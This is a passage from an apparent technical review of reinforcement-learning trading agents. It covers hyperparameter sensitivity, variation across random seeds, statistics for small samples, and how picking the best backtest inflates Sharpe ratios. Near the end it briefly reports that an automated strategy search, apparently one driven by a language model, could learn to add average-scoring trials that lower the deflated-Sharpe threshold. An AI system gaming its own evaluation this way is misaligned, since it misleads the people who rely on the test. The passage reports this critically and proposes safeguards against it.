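The agent's horizon determines which trades seem worth their cost. Suppose a stock earns 0.02% a day and buying it costs 0.5%. At γ = 0.95 the discounted gain is 0.02% × 20 = 0.4%, so the agent should never buy. At γ = 0.99 the gain is 2%, so in the same market the agent should buy and hold.

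A longer horizon also makes learning noisier. If daily rewards are independent, with standard deviation σ, their discounted sum has a standard deviation of σ/√(1 − γ²), which is 3.2σ at γ = 0.95 and 7.1σ at γ = 0.99. An agent whose trades pay off within a day gains nothing from the longer horizon, but has to find the same small signal in more than twice the noise. On a task unrelated to trading, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) found that larger discount factors improved long-range planning but made learning less stable.

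Fathi and Hientzsch trained their hedging agents with discount factors of 0.95, 0.97, 0.99 and 0.999. The distribution of DDPG's hedging costs changed shape as the factor approached one, while the other method's results stayed within their normal variation. The test had no trading costs, so today's hedge had no effect on what the agent could do tomorrow, and the best policy was the same at every discount factor. The changes in DDPG's results must therefore have come from how well it learned or from chance.

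### Network size and training length

A larger network can represent more complicated rules and memorise more noise. In *The use of Reinforcement Learning in Algorithmic Trading*, a student thesis at Delft University of Technology, Mertens (2025) tested this on real prices. The agents used SAC to trade euros against dollars at hourly intervals. They were trained on 70% of the data from 2020 to 2025 and evaluated on the rest. Mertens tried 16 network sizes, from one layer of 8 units to four layers of 64, with five seeds each.

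Wider networks made the most profit on the training data but lost that advantage on the evaluation data, where no size was profitable. The best results came from networks that had settled on a single position and stopped trading, which happened most often with small networks. Arranging about 2,570 weights in five shapes made no clear difference.

The activation function, which sets how each unit responds to its input, seemed to matter. Agents using ReLU, whose output has no upper limit, learned fastest and did best in training, while those using the sigmoid, whose output stays between 0 and 1, did best on the evaluation data. Mertens suggests that the sigmoid's limited range stops a network from reacting too strongly to noise. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, should also discourage memorising, but it had no effect until it was strong enough to stop the agent learning at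 all. Mertens warns that results varied widely and that five seeds may be too few.

Training length works much like network size, because each further pass through the prices gives the network another chance to memorise them. The usual remedy is to save the agent at intervals and keep the version with the best validation score. In *CLaC@FinMMEval 2026 Task 3*, training stops when the Sharpe ratio on validation data has not improved for ten checks in a row. A second Delft thesis, *Feature Engineering in Reinforcement Learning for Algorithmic Trading* (van Oosterhout, 2025), scores each saved agent by

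$$\text{score} = S_{\text{val}} - |S_{\text{val}} - S_{\text{train}}|,$$

where *S* is the Sharpe ratio. An agent with ratios of 3 in training and 1 in validation scores −1, while one with 0.6 and 0.5 scores 0.4. The rule penalises agents that do much better on familiar prices, but van Oosterhout concedes that a lucky agent can still score well on both periods.

### Exploration noise and the entropy bonus

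An agent explores by sometimes trading at random. A DQN usually picks a random trade with some probability, which in van Oosterhout's agents fell from 100% to 2% over the first 40% of training. DDPG adds random noise to each trade. PPO and A2C draw trades from a probability distribution, and many versions add an entropy bonus, a reward for randomness like the one in SAC.

Exploration is less useful in a replay environment than in a game because random trades can't uncover new prices and they incur fees. An on-policy agent learns from rewards that include the cost of its own random trades, so it assigns a lower value to active trading than it would without those trades.

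The entropy bonus can also swamp a weak signal. Suppose an agent chooses between going long and going short, and the better choice earns Δ more. With a bonus of τ times the entropy, its best policy is to make the better choice with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta/\tau}}$$

After a rise, the momentum trader earns 0.1% on average by going long and loses 0.1% by going short, so Δ is 0.002. *p* is then only 0.55 at τ = 0.01, a common value, and 0.88 at τ = 0.001. If the programmer records returns in percent instead of fractions, Δ becomes 0.2, and the agent makes the better choice almost every time at τ = 0.01. Changing the reward's units can therefore change the policy as much as a tenfold change in the bonus.

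Many versions of PPO avoid this by dividing the advantage estimates in each batch by their standard deviation, but the division also enlarges the updates when the estimates are only noise.

### Price history and input features

Researchers don't usually list an agent's inputs as hyperparameters, but they also choose them before training, and the inputs affect the result in the same way. Van Oosterhout measured the effect of inputs on DQN agents that traded euros against dollars once an hour. The agents saw a small, medium or large set of features, with between 0 and 32 hours of history for the trend, momentum and volatility indicators. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the Sharpe ratio over five seeds.

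| Hours of history | Small set | Medium set | Large set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 ± 2.47 | 1.64 ± 1.51 | 0.39 ± 2.25 |
| 1 | 0.41 ± 1.64 | −1.84 ± 2.08 | −0.81 ± 1.13 |
| 2 | 1.21 ± 2.09 | −0.33 ± 1.72 | −2.43 ± 2.25 |
| 4 | −0.37 ± 2.50 | −0.56 ± 2.55 | −0.65 ± 2.57 |
| 8 | −0.01 ± 1.68 | −1.43 ± 2.77 | −0.91 ± 2.75 |
| 16 | 0.28 ± 2.81 | −1.54 ± 1.65 | −1.67 ± 2.90 |
| 32 | −0.68 ± 2.13 | −1.30 ± 2.05 | −2.60 ± 1.17 |

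Individual cells are unreliable because most of the standard deviations are larger than the averages. The overall decline is more convincing. Across the three sets, the average ratio falls from 0.93 with no history to −1.53 with 32 hours, and the difference has a standard error of about 0.7, based on variation between seeds. Van Oosterhout attributes the decline to overfitting, which is consistent with the size of the network and the amount of training data. Nine indicators over 33 hours make about 300 inputs, so the network's first layer has more than 9,000 weights, while the training period has only about 6,500 hourly prices.

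The agents were tested only on about 12 weeks at the end of 2024, when the euro fell. Betting against the euro throughout had a Sharpe ratio of 2.9, higher than any agent's average. Van Oosterhout tuned the learning rate and the other settings with a small feature set and four hours of history, then used the same values in every test. A long history might hurt performance less with a smaller network or a lower learning rate.

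Other inputs seemed to matter too. Agents given no information about their own position averaged −2.48, and agents given the time they had held it averaged −0.03. Agents given one momentum indicator averaged 0.58 or 0.70, depending on the indicator, but agents given all three averaged −2.44. Reordering the same five features changed the average from 0.58 to −0.37. Input order affects a fully connected network only by changing which random starting weights each input gets, so this gap of nearly one point is due to chance. A similar gap between two feature sets would therefore not show that one is better.

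### Rewards, costs and news

The reward function sets the agent's goal, so it can matter more than all the other settings. In DeepTrader, switching from a reward for low drawdown to one for high return doubled the drawdown. Fathi and Hientzsch used a reward that subtracts a multiple of the squared profit or loss, and a larger multiple narrowed the spread of hedging results, as they intended.

A cost penalty, which may be higher than the real fee, discourages trading. The momentum trader's rule is profitable only if a reversal costs less than 0.22%, so a penalty just above that makes a constant position the better choice. Mertens observes that costs push agents towards holding a constant position. Mertens also argues that by the time an agent predicts well enough to cover its costs in training, it is already close to overfitting.

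News appeared to have a large effect in *SOTA* (Xie and Liu, 2026), which trains a language model, Qwen3.8-27B, to trade options on nine large US stocks and a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The model first learned to imitate the most successful simulated trading records of a stronger model that had been given the news. It then trained with reinforcement learning, with the change in the logarithm of the portfolio's value as its reward. Xie and Liu ran this second stage with and without news and tested both versions over the same six months.

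| Version | Return | Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without news | 18.32% | 1.60 | 8.96% |
| Reinforcement learning with news | −2.72% | −0.16 | 31.69% |
| Imitation only | −10.19% | −1.25 | 15.56% |

News may well hurt performance at this stage, since the text can help a model recognise individual training days. But this experiment is weak evidence for that. Xie and Liu list only one seed, and a Sharpe ratio estimated from six months of returns has an error of about 1.4, so the gap of 1.76 could be due to chance. Only 29% of the better version's trades made money, and it relied on a few large wins. Xie and Liu also saved the model every 10 updates during its 40 updates of training, evaluated each saved version on the test period, and reported the one from update 20. If the test results influenced that choice, the 18.32% is not an out-of-sample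 result.

### Why the best setting changes

The settings depend on one another, so tuning them one at a time can miss the best combination. A larger batch makes each update less noisy, which can allow a higher learning rate. The right discount factor depends on how often the agent trades, and the right entropy bonus depends on the scale of the rewards. Such rules of thumb don't always hold. In *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks*, the default learning rate generally still did best, although some researchers advise raising it in proportion to the batch size or its square root.

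The best setting also depends on the market. If the true value of a trade drifts by a small random amount each day, the earlier agent that keeps a running estimate of what a trade earns tracks it best with a learning rate of roughly the typical size of the drift divided by the typical size of the noise. With daily noise of 1%, the best rate is about 0.001 for a drift of 0.001% a day and 0.01 for a drift of 0.01%. If the market starts to change ten times faster, the old rate is ten times too low. A long price history helps when patterns last and hurts when they reverse before the window has moved on.

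Even in an unchanged market, a researcher may pick a different setting each year because the scores are noisy. Van Oosterhout tuned with a single seed on prices from an earlier period, although Sharpe ratios in the main experiments typically varied by about two points from seed to seed. A researcher who tests each setting with only one seed can hardly tell whether it is good or just lucky.

### How researchers search for settings

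Grid search tries every combination of a few chosen values for each setting. It is simple and easy to repeat, but the number of combinations multiplies with each added setting. Four settings with five values each make 625 combinations, and training each combination with five seeds takes 3,125 runs. TradeMaster's grid had 36 combinations, and Gort and colleagues used a grid of 2,700 for cryptocurrency trading.

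Random search, which samples combinations of hyperparameter values, often works better than a grid when only a few settings matter, because each trial tests a new value of those settings instead of repeating the same three or four. *CLaC@FinMMEval 2026 Task 3* tries 180 random combinations for each of eight pairs of algorithm and asset, or 1,440 in all. It selects the best combination for each pair on one validation period, from January 2023 to August 2024.

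Guided search uses earlier trials to choose the next one. One such method, the tree-structured Parzen estimator, is available in the widely used tool Optuna. It divides the trials into a good group and the rest, estimates how common each value is in both groups, and then tries values that are common in the good group and rare in the other. *News-Aware Direct Reinforcement Trading for Financial Markets* (2025) uses it to choose the discount factor, the learning rate and the length of the price history, which it treats as a hyperparameter. Its discount factors run from 0.90 to 0.995, which correspond to horizons of 10 to 200 steps. *Self-Supervised Auxiliary Task Discovery for Stable Reinforcement Learning in Stock Trading* (2026) uses a similar tool, Hyperopt, to search networks of one to eight layers and 5 to 50 passes over each batch. When scores are noisy, a trial can score well by luck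 and lead a guided search to try similar settings next.

Evolutionary selection tunes hyperparameters while the agents train. FinRL-Podracer, a 2021 system from FinRL's developers, trains a population of agents in parallel on many processors, ranks them, and builds the next generation from the best. This saves computing time because weak agents don't train to the end. But the winner has passed several rounds of selection, each of which can favour lucky agents, so its success may owe more to how it was trained and selected than to its final hyperparameters.

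### Measuring sensitivity

The simplest way to measure sensitivity is to plot performance against one hyperparameter. According to *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an algorithm is insensitive if the curve stays flat over a wide range and highly sensitive if it changes a lot within a narrow range. Plotting becomes impractical with many hyperparameters or environments.

Adkins and colleagues define sensitivity as the performance an algorithm gains when someone tunes it separately for each environment. They first put scores from different environments on a common scale. If p(e, h) is the average performance of setting *h* in environment *e*, and p₅ and p₉₅ are the 5th and 95th percentiles of all the results there, the normalised score is

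$$\Gamma(e,h) = \frac{p(e,h) - p_5(e)}{p_{95}(e) - p_5(e)}$$

The sensitivity Φ, for a set of *N* environments, is

$$\Phi = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{e}\max_h \Gamma(e,h) \;-\; \max_h \frac{1}{N}\sum_{e}\Gamma(e,h)$$

The first term uses the best setting for each environment, and the second uses the single setting that does best on average. For example, suppose the environments are two market years. Setting A scores 0.9 in the first and 0.2 in the second, and setting B scores 0.4 and 0.8. Tuning for each year gives an average of (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85. The best fixed setting is B, which averages 0.6, so Φ is 0.85 − 0.6 = 0.25. A trader can't tune for a year that hasn't happened yet, so here Φ measures the gain from yearly tuning that the trader can't get.

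Adkins and colleagues also define an effective dimensionality, the smallest number of settings that someone must tune for each environment to reach 95% of the fully tuned score. They tested versions of PPO on five simulated robots, running each of 625 combinations of four settings 200 times, for a total of more than 4.3 million runs. Normalising the advantage estimates improved tuned performance but increased sensitivity to the settings, so part of the improvement depended on more careful tuning.

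Trading researchers would struggle to copy this because luck can raise Φ even when all settings are equally good. Suppose 36 equally good settings are each tested once in each of three years, with independent errors. The top-scoring settings for each year will still beat the setting with the best average score, and Φ comes out at about 0.9 standard deviations of the error instead of zero. Adkins and colleagues reduce this effect with their 200 runs. More seeds would only partly help a trading researcher, since every seed trades in the same three years.

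*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) uses a measure that takes less computation, the rank correlation between each setting and the score. In one of its comparisons on games and control tasks, the learning rate accounts for 31% of the total correlation. This measure misses settings that work best in the middle of their range, because performance rises and then falls, so the correlation can be close to zero.

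*Plan Before You Trade* (2026) has a better design for trading data. It studies a method that adapts trained agents while they trade, varying the size of the adaptation steps over a hundredfold range. It compares runs with the same seed, breaks the results down by test year, and counts how often each step size did best. The researchers ran this analysis after the main experiments and did not use it to choose any setting.

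## Why identical training runs give different traders

Two agents trained with the same prices, simulator and hyperparameters can trade differently, because training depends on random choices and rounding errors. This difference can be larger than the effect of the settings a researcher is comparing.

### Where the randomness comes from

The random seed fixes the agent's starting weights, the trades it tries while exploring, and the order in which it learns from its data. Off-policy algorithms pick a random batch of old trades for every update, and PPO usually shuffles its recent trades before each pass over them. The seed also fixes any randomness in the environment, although an environment that replays historical data is random only if the program varies the starting date or the assets.

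A graphics processor adds many numbers in parallel and may add them in a different order each time, even when the seed is fixed. Order matters because the chip rounds every intermediate result. With about seven significant digits, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, and subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0. Subtracting first and adding 1 afterwards gives 1. Most real discrepancies are far smaller, but a fixed seed doesn't guarantee identical agents. When Lin and colleagues trained five agents from one seed, the best and worst test returns were about 390 percentage points apart.

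In *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018) wrote a version of DQN that gave identical results every time, then let the sources of randomness vary one at a time. For each source, they trained five agents to play the video game Breakout. The table gives the standard deviation of the final scores as a percentage of the average.

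| What varied between runs | Spread of final scores |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% |
| Choice of old moves for each update | 6.7% |
| Arithmetic on the graphics processor | 12.4% |
| Exploration | 16.9% |
| Random events in the game | 37.7% |
| Starting weights | 43.6% |

Each row covers five agents, so the order of the rows is only a rough guide to which factors matter most. Nagarajan and colleagues could not establish, for example, that starting weights matter more than exploration.

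Programmers can remove all this variation on a given machine. With the robot simulator *GzDRL* (2026), five runs from one seed produced identical networks at every checkpoint. Five runs from different seeds still varied by 7% in final return. A repeatable run is useful for finding errors, but its result may still be due to luck.

### How small differences grow

A trading agent's own trades affect what it learns from next, whereas an image classifier trains on the same images whatever it predicts. Suppose two copies of an agent value buying a stock and staying in cash almost equally, and a rounding error leads one to buy. That copy then learns from the results of holding the stock, while the other learns from the results of holding cash. Their estimates move apart, which makes their later trades differ more. Nagarajan and colleagues call this the cascading effect. In their experiment, rounding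 differences took tens of thousands of steps to change the agents' moves, yet by the end of training the scores varied by 12%.

A replay environment should dampen the effect, since both copies see the same prices and only their cash and holdings differ. But prices carry only a weak signal, so many policies earn about the same in training, and two runs can settle on quite different stocks.

In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) compared reinforcement learning with supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples. They ran two reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and SAC, 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. On the tasks that at least some runs of every algorithm learned, the middle 90% of PPO's runs spanned an average of 29% of the possible range of scores. The widest such span in their supervised tests was 5%.

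The results often didn't follow a bell curve either. On one task, 30% of PPO's runs failed outright while most others did well, and the usual summary, the average plus or minus one standard deviation, gave a range that didn't include the failures.

### What a few runs can hide

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated running robot ten times with TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group's learning curves. The two averages looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test gave p = 0.0016. That p-value probably overstates how unusual the split was, because neighbouring points on a learning curve aren't independent. Still, anyone who had switched on a new feature for one of the groups would have attributed the gap to that feature. According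 to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement-learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, showed how variation between runs affects published rankings. They ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 video games, then repeatedly drew small samples from the results. Some published scores were far from the 100-run values, and for one pair of algorithms the published order was probably wrong. Estimating the median score across the games precisely would take 50 to 100 runs, which is impractical for most researchers. On another benchmark, several algorithms presented as improvements won only 50% to 70% of comparisons between single runs.

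### Five runs of a portfolio agent

Djomo Goimba (2026), in *Seed Sensitivity and Risk Efficiency in PPO-Based Portfolio Allocation*, trained five trading agents that differed only in their seeds, with little tuning. Each agent divided its money among Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon and Alphabet and paid a 0.1% fee on turnover. The agents trained on daily prices from January 2018 to July 2024, and the test ran for 412 trading days, to March 2026.

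| Strategy | Total return | Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, seed 456 | 132.6% | 1.78 | 29.0% |
| PPO, seed 123 | 74.3% | 1.29 | 31.0% |
| PPO, seed 789 | 35.5% | 0.69 | 32.5% |
| PPO, seed 42 | 10.1% | 0.34 | 29.4% |
| PPO, seed 999 | −11.4% | −0.16 | 28.6% |
| PPO, average | 48.2% | 0.79 | 30.1% |
| Buy-and-hold | 36.1% | 0.81 | 26.5% |
| Equal-weight, rebalanced daily | 33.6% | 0.83 | 26.5% |
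| Momentum rule | 41.5% | 0.94 | 24.8% |
| Minimum-variance portfolio | 52.3% | 0.91 | 19.3% |

Two of the five agents beat buy-and-hold. The average agent earned 12 points more than buy-and-hold, with a standard error of about 25 points. It had about the same Sharpe ratio and a deeper drawdown. The minimum-variance row is hard to trust because, according to the paper's figures, that portfolio never held more than 20.2% in any of the five stocks. This makes it nearly identical to the equal-weight portfolio, yet it returned 19 points more.

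Much of the spread between runs comes from how concentrated the agents' portfolios were. On average, they were more concentrated than an even split between two stocks, so the random seed largely determined which companies an agent held. The agents also replaced 30.5% of the portfolio a day, which cost about 7.7% a year in fees.

A comparison of two studies from one research group also suggests this. *PRUDEX-Compass* (Sun, Qin and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for trading agents, tested PPO on what appear to be the same 29 US stocks and test years as TradeMaster, also with five seeds. It used different settings, and the spread between seeds was far larger than in TradeMaster.

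| PPO's return in | TradeMaster | PRUDEX-Compass |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 20.99 ± 0.09% | 21.5 ± 10.1% |
| 2020 | 7.10 ± 0.38% | 18.3 ± 8.4% |
| 2021 | 16.52 ± 0.20% | 13.1 ± 4.4% |

In PRUDEX-Compass, the entropy of PPO's portfolio was 1.82, which corresponds to about six equal holdings. TradeMaster's agents tracked the index closely and probably held nearly everything. An agent that holds the whole market gets the market's return regardless of its random seed.

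The spread between seeds also varies for AlphaGen, a method that uses PPO to search for formulas that predict returns. *AI Trading's Alpha Singularity* (2026) reports a Sharpe ratio of 1.33 for AlphaGen with one seed and −3.06 with another, on the same held-out prices. The paper's own system scored 1.87, but with a single seed. In *AlphaSAGE* (2025), five runs of AlphaGen on large Chinese stocks averaged 0.84 with a standard deviation of 0.13. *PPO-HRAP* (2026) also reports a small spread in returns over five seeds for an agent that trades a fund tracking the S&P 500, but only single runs for two other funds. Seed sensitivity therefore depends on the market, the test period and the settings as well as the algorithm, so researchers have to measure it each time.

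### Summarising a handful of runs

A bootstrap interval estimates how much an average might change if someone repeated the runs. A program draws five results at random from the five available, allowing repeats, and averages them. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. For Djomo Goimba's five returns, the interval runs from about 7% to 96%, so it contains the returns of all four comparison portfolios. The paper reports −11% to 133%, which are the returns of the worst and best seeds.

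Even the correct bootstrap interval is too narrow, because resampling can't produce a run outside the range of the original five. A t-distribution interval, which allows for small samples, runs from −22% to 119%, with a half-width of about 150% of the average. On the robot tasks in *CRAX* (2026), the half-width at five seeds was 22% of the average, and the researchers saw little reason to run many more seeds on most tasks.

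Agarwal and colleagues recommend pooling runs across tasks and resampling within each task so that every task keeps its share. They also recommend three summaries, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose five runs of agent A return 4%, 5%, 6%, 7% and 8%, and five runs of agent B return −20%, 2%, 9%, 14% and 25%, so that both agents average 6%.

The interquartile mean drops the bottom and top quarters of the runs and averages the rest. With five runs, it drops one at each end, which gives 6% for A and 8.3% for B. One extreme result can't distort it, and it needs fewer runs than the median to reach the same precision. But it leaves out the run that lost 20%, which an investor would want to know about.

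A performance profile keeps every run. It shows the share of runs that score above each level:

| Return above | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| −10% | 100% | 80% |
| 0% | 100% | 80% |
| 5% | 60% | 60% |
| 10% | 0% | 40% |

A cautious investor would choose A and a bold one might choose B.

A rank distribution shows how often each method comes first, second and so on. If every run of A is compared with every run of B, B wins 15 of the 25 pairings and so ranks first 60% of the time. Ranks don't reflect the size of a win or loss, so B's 20% loss counts no more than a narrow defeat.

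PRUDEX-Compass applies these tools to trading. It scores agents on six axes: profitability, risk control, universality (working across markets), diversity, reliability and explainability. An outer ring marks which of 17 measures a study has reported. Sun and colleagues tested eight methods on US stocks, Chinese stocks, cryptocurrencies and currencies, with three test years and five seeds each, giving 60 results per method. The reliability score is the area under the performance profile. Every method gets a placeholder score of 50 for explainability.

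On the profit measures, the market average, an equal-weight portfolio, scores 50, and a result 20% better in relative terms scores 100. If the market average earns 10%, an agent that earns 11% scores 75. The formula fails when the market average is negative, since an agent that loses 6% while the market loses 5% scores 100.

The group's own method, AlphaMix+, came out best on the five axes they measured. But it ranked in the top two for total return only 27% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if all eight methods were equally good. The 60 results also cover only 12 combinations of market and year. Resampling the seeds leaves those 12 fixed, so the confidence bands don't show how the methods would perform in a different market or year.

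### What five runs can prove

The rank-sum test compares two methods by ranking all their runs together. With five runs of each, there are 252 ways to choose which five of the ten ranks belong to the first method, all equally likely if the methods are equally good. In the two most extreme outcomes, every run of one method beats every run of the other, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008. *GoAnt* (Zhao and Sha, 2026), a paper on a system that searches for trading signals, also uses five seeds per method and compares the methods by rank.

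With five runs per method, the better method can lose at most two of the 25 pairings and still be significant at the usual 5% level. Two losses give p = 0.032, and three give 0.056. With three runs per method, the smallest possible p-value is 2/20, or 0.1, so no result can be significant at that level.

Comparing many methods makes it harder to show that any two differ. Eight methods form 28 pairs, and the standard Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.05/28, or about 0.002. Five runs per method are too few to meet that threshold, even if every run of one method beats every run of the other.

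With five runs per method, a t-test detects a difference of two standard deviations about four times in five. In Djomo Goimba's study, that would be a Sharpe ratio difference of about 1.5. Detecting a difference of 0.3 equally often would take about 100 seeds per method, and the result would still apply only to those 412 days. A Sharpe ratio measured over that period has an error of about 0.8 from the market alone, which extra seeds don't reduce.

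### The best seed and the average portfolio

If a researcher trains five agents that differ only by luck, the best will beat the average by about 1.2 standard deviations. Djomo Goimba's best agent had a Sharpe ratio 0.99 above the average, or 1.3 standard deviations, roughly what luck would produce. Reporting only that agent would have made an ordinary method appear to have twice the Sharpe ratio of buy-and-hold. Henderson and colleagues criticise researchers in other fields for reporting only their top few runs. Choosing a seed by its validation score is legitimate if the researcher then reports whatever that seed earns in the test period. Choosing by the test score inflates the result, and the inflation grows with the number of trials.

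A researcher can also use all the seeds and hold the average of their portfolios. Before fees, the combined portfolio's daily return is the average of the agents' daily returns, so its expected return doesn't improve, but it depends less on luck. Returns that vary by 57 points between single seeds would vary by about 25 between groups of five. Volatility and fees usually fall too, because some of the agents' positions and trades cancel out, so the Sharpe ratio can exceed the agents' average.

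AlphaMix+ combines several SAC agents in roughly this way, though it also changes how they train. On US stocks in 2020, single SAC agents returned 7.8 ± 21.1% and AlphaMix+ returned 12.7 ± 1.7%. Portfolio entropy rose from 1.61 to 3.22, equivalent to going from about 5 equal holdings to about 25, out of 29 stocks. Much of the stability therefore probably came from holding nearly all the stocks. Similarly, if five agents each put all their money into a different one of Djomo Goimba's five stocks, their average would be the equal-weight portfolio, which needs no training.

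Averaging across seeds can't remove errors that all the agents share. The agents learn from the same price history, so they can all fit the same accidental pattern, and they all face the same change in the market afterwards. If some runs learned a real signal and others failed, averaging dilutes the signal. Dropping the failures would help, but the researcher would have to identify them from validation scores, which partly depend on luck.

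## How picking the best backtest overstates performance

The best of five equally good agents beats their average by about 1.2 standard deviations by luck alone, and many researchers compare far more than five. TradeMaster's grid has 36 settings, and *CLaC@FinMMEval 2026 Task 3* tries 180 settings for each pair of algorithm and asset. The more versions a researcher tries, the better the winner looks, even if none of them can predict prices.

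### The expected best of N strategies

Suppose a strategy has no skill, so its true Sharpe ratio is zero, and its daily returns are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Its average daily return over a year of 252 trading days has a standard error of σ/√252. Dividing this average by σ and multiplying by √252 gives the annual Sharpe ratio, which has a standard error of 1. With *y* years of data, the standard error is 1/√*y*.

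Backtesting *N* such strategies on one year of data therefore amounts to drawing *N* numbers from the standard normal distribution and keeping the largest. The chance that all of them fall below *x* is Φ(x) to the power *N*, where Φ(x) is the chance that a single draw does. When *N* is large, this is close to a Gumbel distribution, the usual approximation for the largest of many draws. Its mean gives the formula that Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) derive in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*:

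$$\mathbb{E}[\max\nolimits_N] \approx 0.423\,z_N + 0.577\,z_{eN}$$

Here *z*ₙ is the level that one draw in *n* exceeds on average, and *e* is about 2.718. The weight 0.577 is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, and 0.423 is one minus that constant. For *N* = 50 the two levels are 2.054 and 2.439, so a researcher who tries 50 worthless strategies on a year of prices should expect the best one to have a ratio of 0.423 × 2.054 + 0.577 × 2.439, or about 2.3, which would look excellent.

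| Strategies tried | Expected best Sharpe ratio, 1 year of data | 5 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 |
| 50 | 2.28 | 1.02 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 |

Going from 10 strategies with no skill to 1,000 only doubles the expected best Sharpe ratio, but that figure rises quickly as the record gets shorter. Bailey and colleagues calculate that with five years of data, a researcher who tries more than 45 independent strategies is almost sure to find one with a Sharpe ratio of 1 but no skill. On the 87 days of prices that Gort and colleagues used to tune their cryptocurrency agents, the best of 50 strategies with no skill would have an average Sharpe ratio of about 4.7.

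If some settings are truly better than others, part of the winner's lead is real. Suppose the true Sharpe ratios of 50 settings vary with a standard deviation of 0.3. After one year of data, the winner's ratio will appear to be about 2.4 above the average setting's, but only about 0.2 of that is real. After five years, it will appear to be 1.2 above average, of which 0.4 is real. Picking the best setting is still worth doing, but the winner's score is a poor forecast of how it will perform. *Post Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* (2026) covers how to estimate the winner's true ratio. In the simplest case, where all the strategies are equally good, the estimate is the average of all their scores.

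### Overlapping trials

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, but fifty settings of one algorithm rarely are, because the agents learn from the same prices and often hold the same assets. If every pair of strategies has a correlation of ρ, the expected lead of the best over the group's average is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.9, the lead among 50 strategies falls from 2.3 to 0.7. TradeMaster's agents mostly tracked the Dow, so choosing among them could not inflate the result much. Correlation does not remove luck that all the strategies share, such as a rising market.

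Bailey and colleagues suggest estimating the number of independent trials with principal component analysis, which finds how many separate patterns account for most of the variation in a set of series. Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, studied searches in which a language model proposed and revised trading strategies, and found that 100 recorded trials amounted to 6 to 8 independent ones. That would lower the expected best result from 2.5 standard errors to about 1.4.

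A researcher also has to decide what to count as a trial. *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026) gives the example of four prompts and three memory settings, with each combination run five times. Someone who picks by the average of the five runs chooses among 12 candidates, while someone who picks the best single run chooses among up to 60. By the same reasoning, TradeMaster's 36 settings and five seeds give either 36 or 180 candidates. The count should also include versions that the researcher abandoned, or changed after looking at their returns. The automated search in *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) keeps a complete count by sending every candidate through one evaluation step that records it.

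### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed a correction for two things that make a Sharpe ratio look more convincing than it is. One is selection among many trials, and the other is returns that do not follow a normal distribution. The calculation starts with a threshold,

$$SR_0 = \sqrt{V}\;\mathbb{E}[\max\nolimits_N],$$

where *V* is the variance of the trials' Sharpe ratios. This is the score that the best of *N* trials would reach by luck. The researcher then compares the winner's ratio with it:

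$$DSR = \Phi\!\left(\frac{(SR - SR_0)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1 - s\,SR + \frac{k-1}{4}\,SR^2}}\right)$$

Here *SR* is the winner's daily ratio (not annualized), *T* is the number of days, *s* is the skewness of the returns (negative if large losses are more common than large gains), and *k* is their kurtosis (3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme days are common).

Suppose the best of 50 settings has an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.5 over 252 days, which is 0.157 a day. If the researcher had tried only that strategy, the threshold would be zero and the deflated Sharpe ratio would be 99.3%. With 50 trials whose ratios vary only by chance, the threshold is 0.144 a day, the best ratio expected from luck alone, and the deflated Sharpe ratio is 59%. The winner would need an annual ratio of nearly 4 to reach 95%. Strategies with rare large losses, such as short straddles, have a wider margin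 of error. In this example, a skewness of −1 and a kurtosis of 10 would make it about 9% wider than normally distributed returns would.

The 59% is the chance that a strategy whose true Sharpe ratio equals the threshold would have scored lower than this one did. It is not the probability that the strategy has skill. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists this kind of confusion among five common errors. The threshold also isn't based on buy-and-hold performance, so an agent that learned only to hold stocks would pass easily after a long enough rise in the market.

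With many trials and a short test, almost no strategy passes. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) reports 545 recorded trials and 139 test days, which put the Sharpe ratio threshold at 0.26 a day, or about 4.1 a year. None of its strategies came close. Counting all 545 trials may be too strict, since most were other measurements, such as forecasting scores, rather than Sharpe ratios of competing strategies. But even 50 trials would have given a threshold of about 3.1 a year with the same test days.

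Gençay found that adding trials with average scores can lower the threshold without producing a better strategy. Each such trial raises *N* slightly, which raises the threshold, but it also reduces *V*, which lowers the threshold by more. If a researcher with 50 trials adds 50 more that all score the average, *V* falls by half and the threshold drops by about 22%. An automated search that chooses its own trials could learn to do this, and a person could do it by accident while testing many near-copies of one setting. Gençay proposes fixing a minimum for *V* in advance, or never letting the threshold fall during a search.

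### The probability of backtest overfitting

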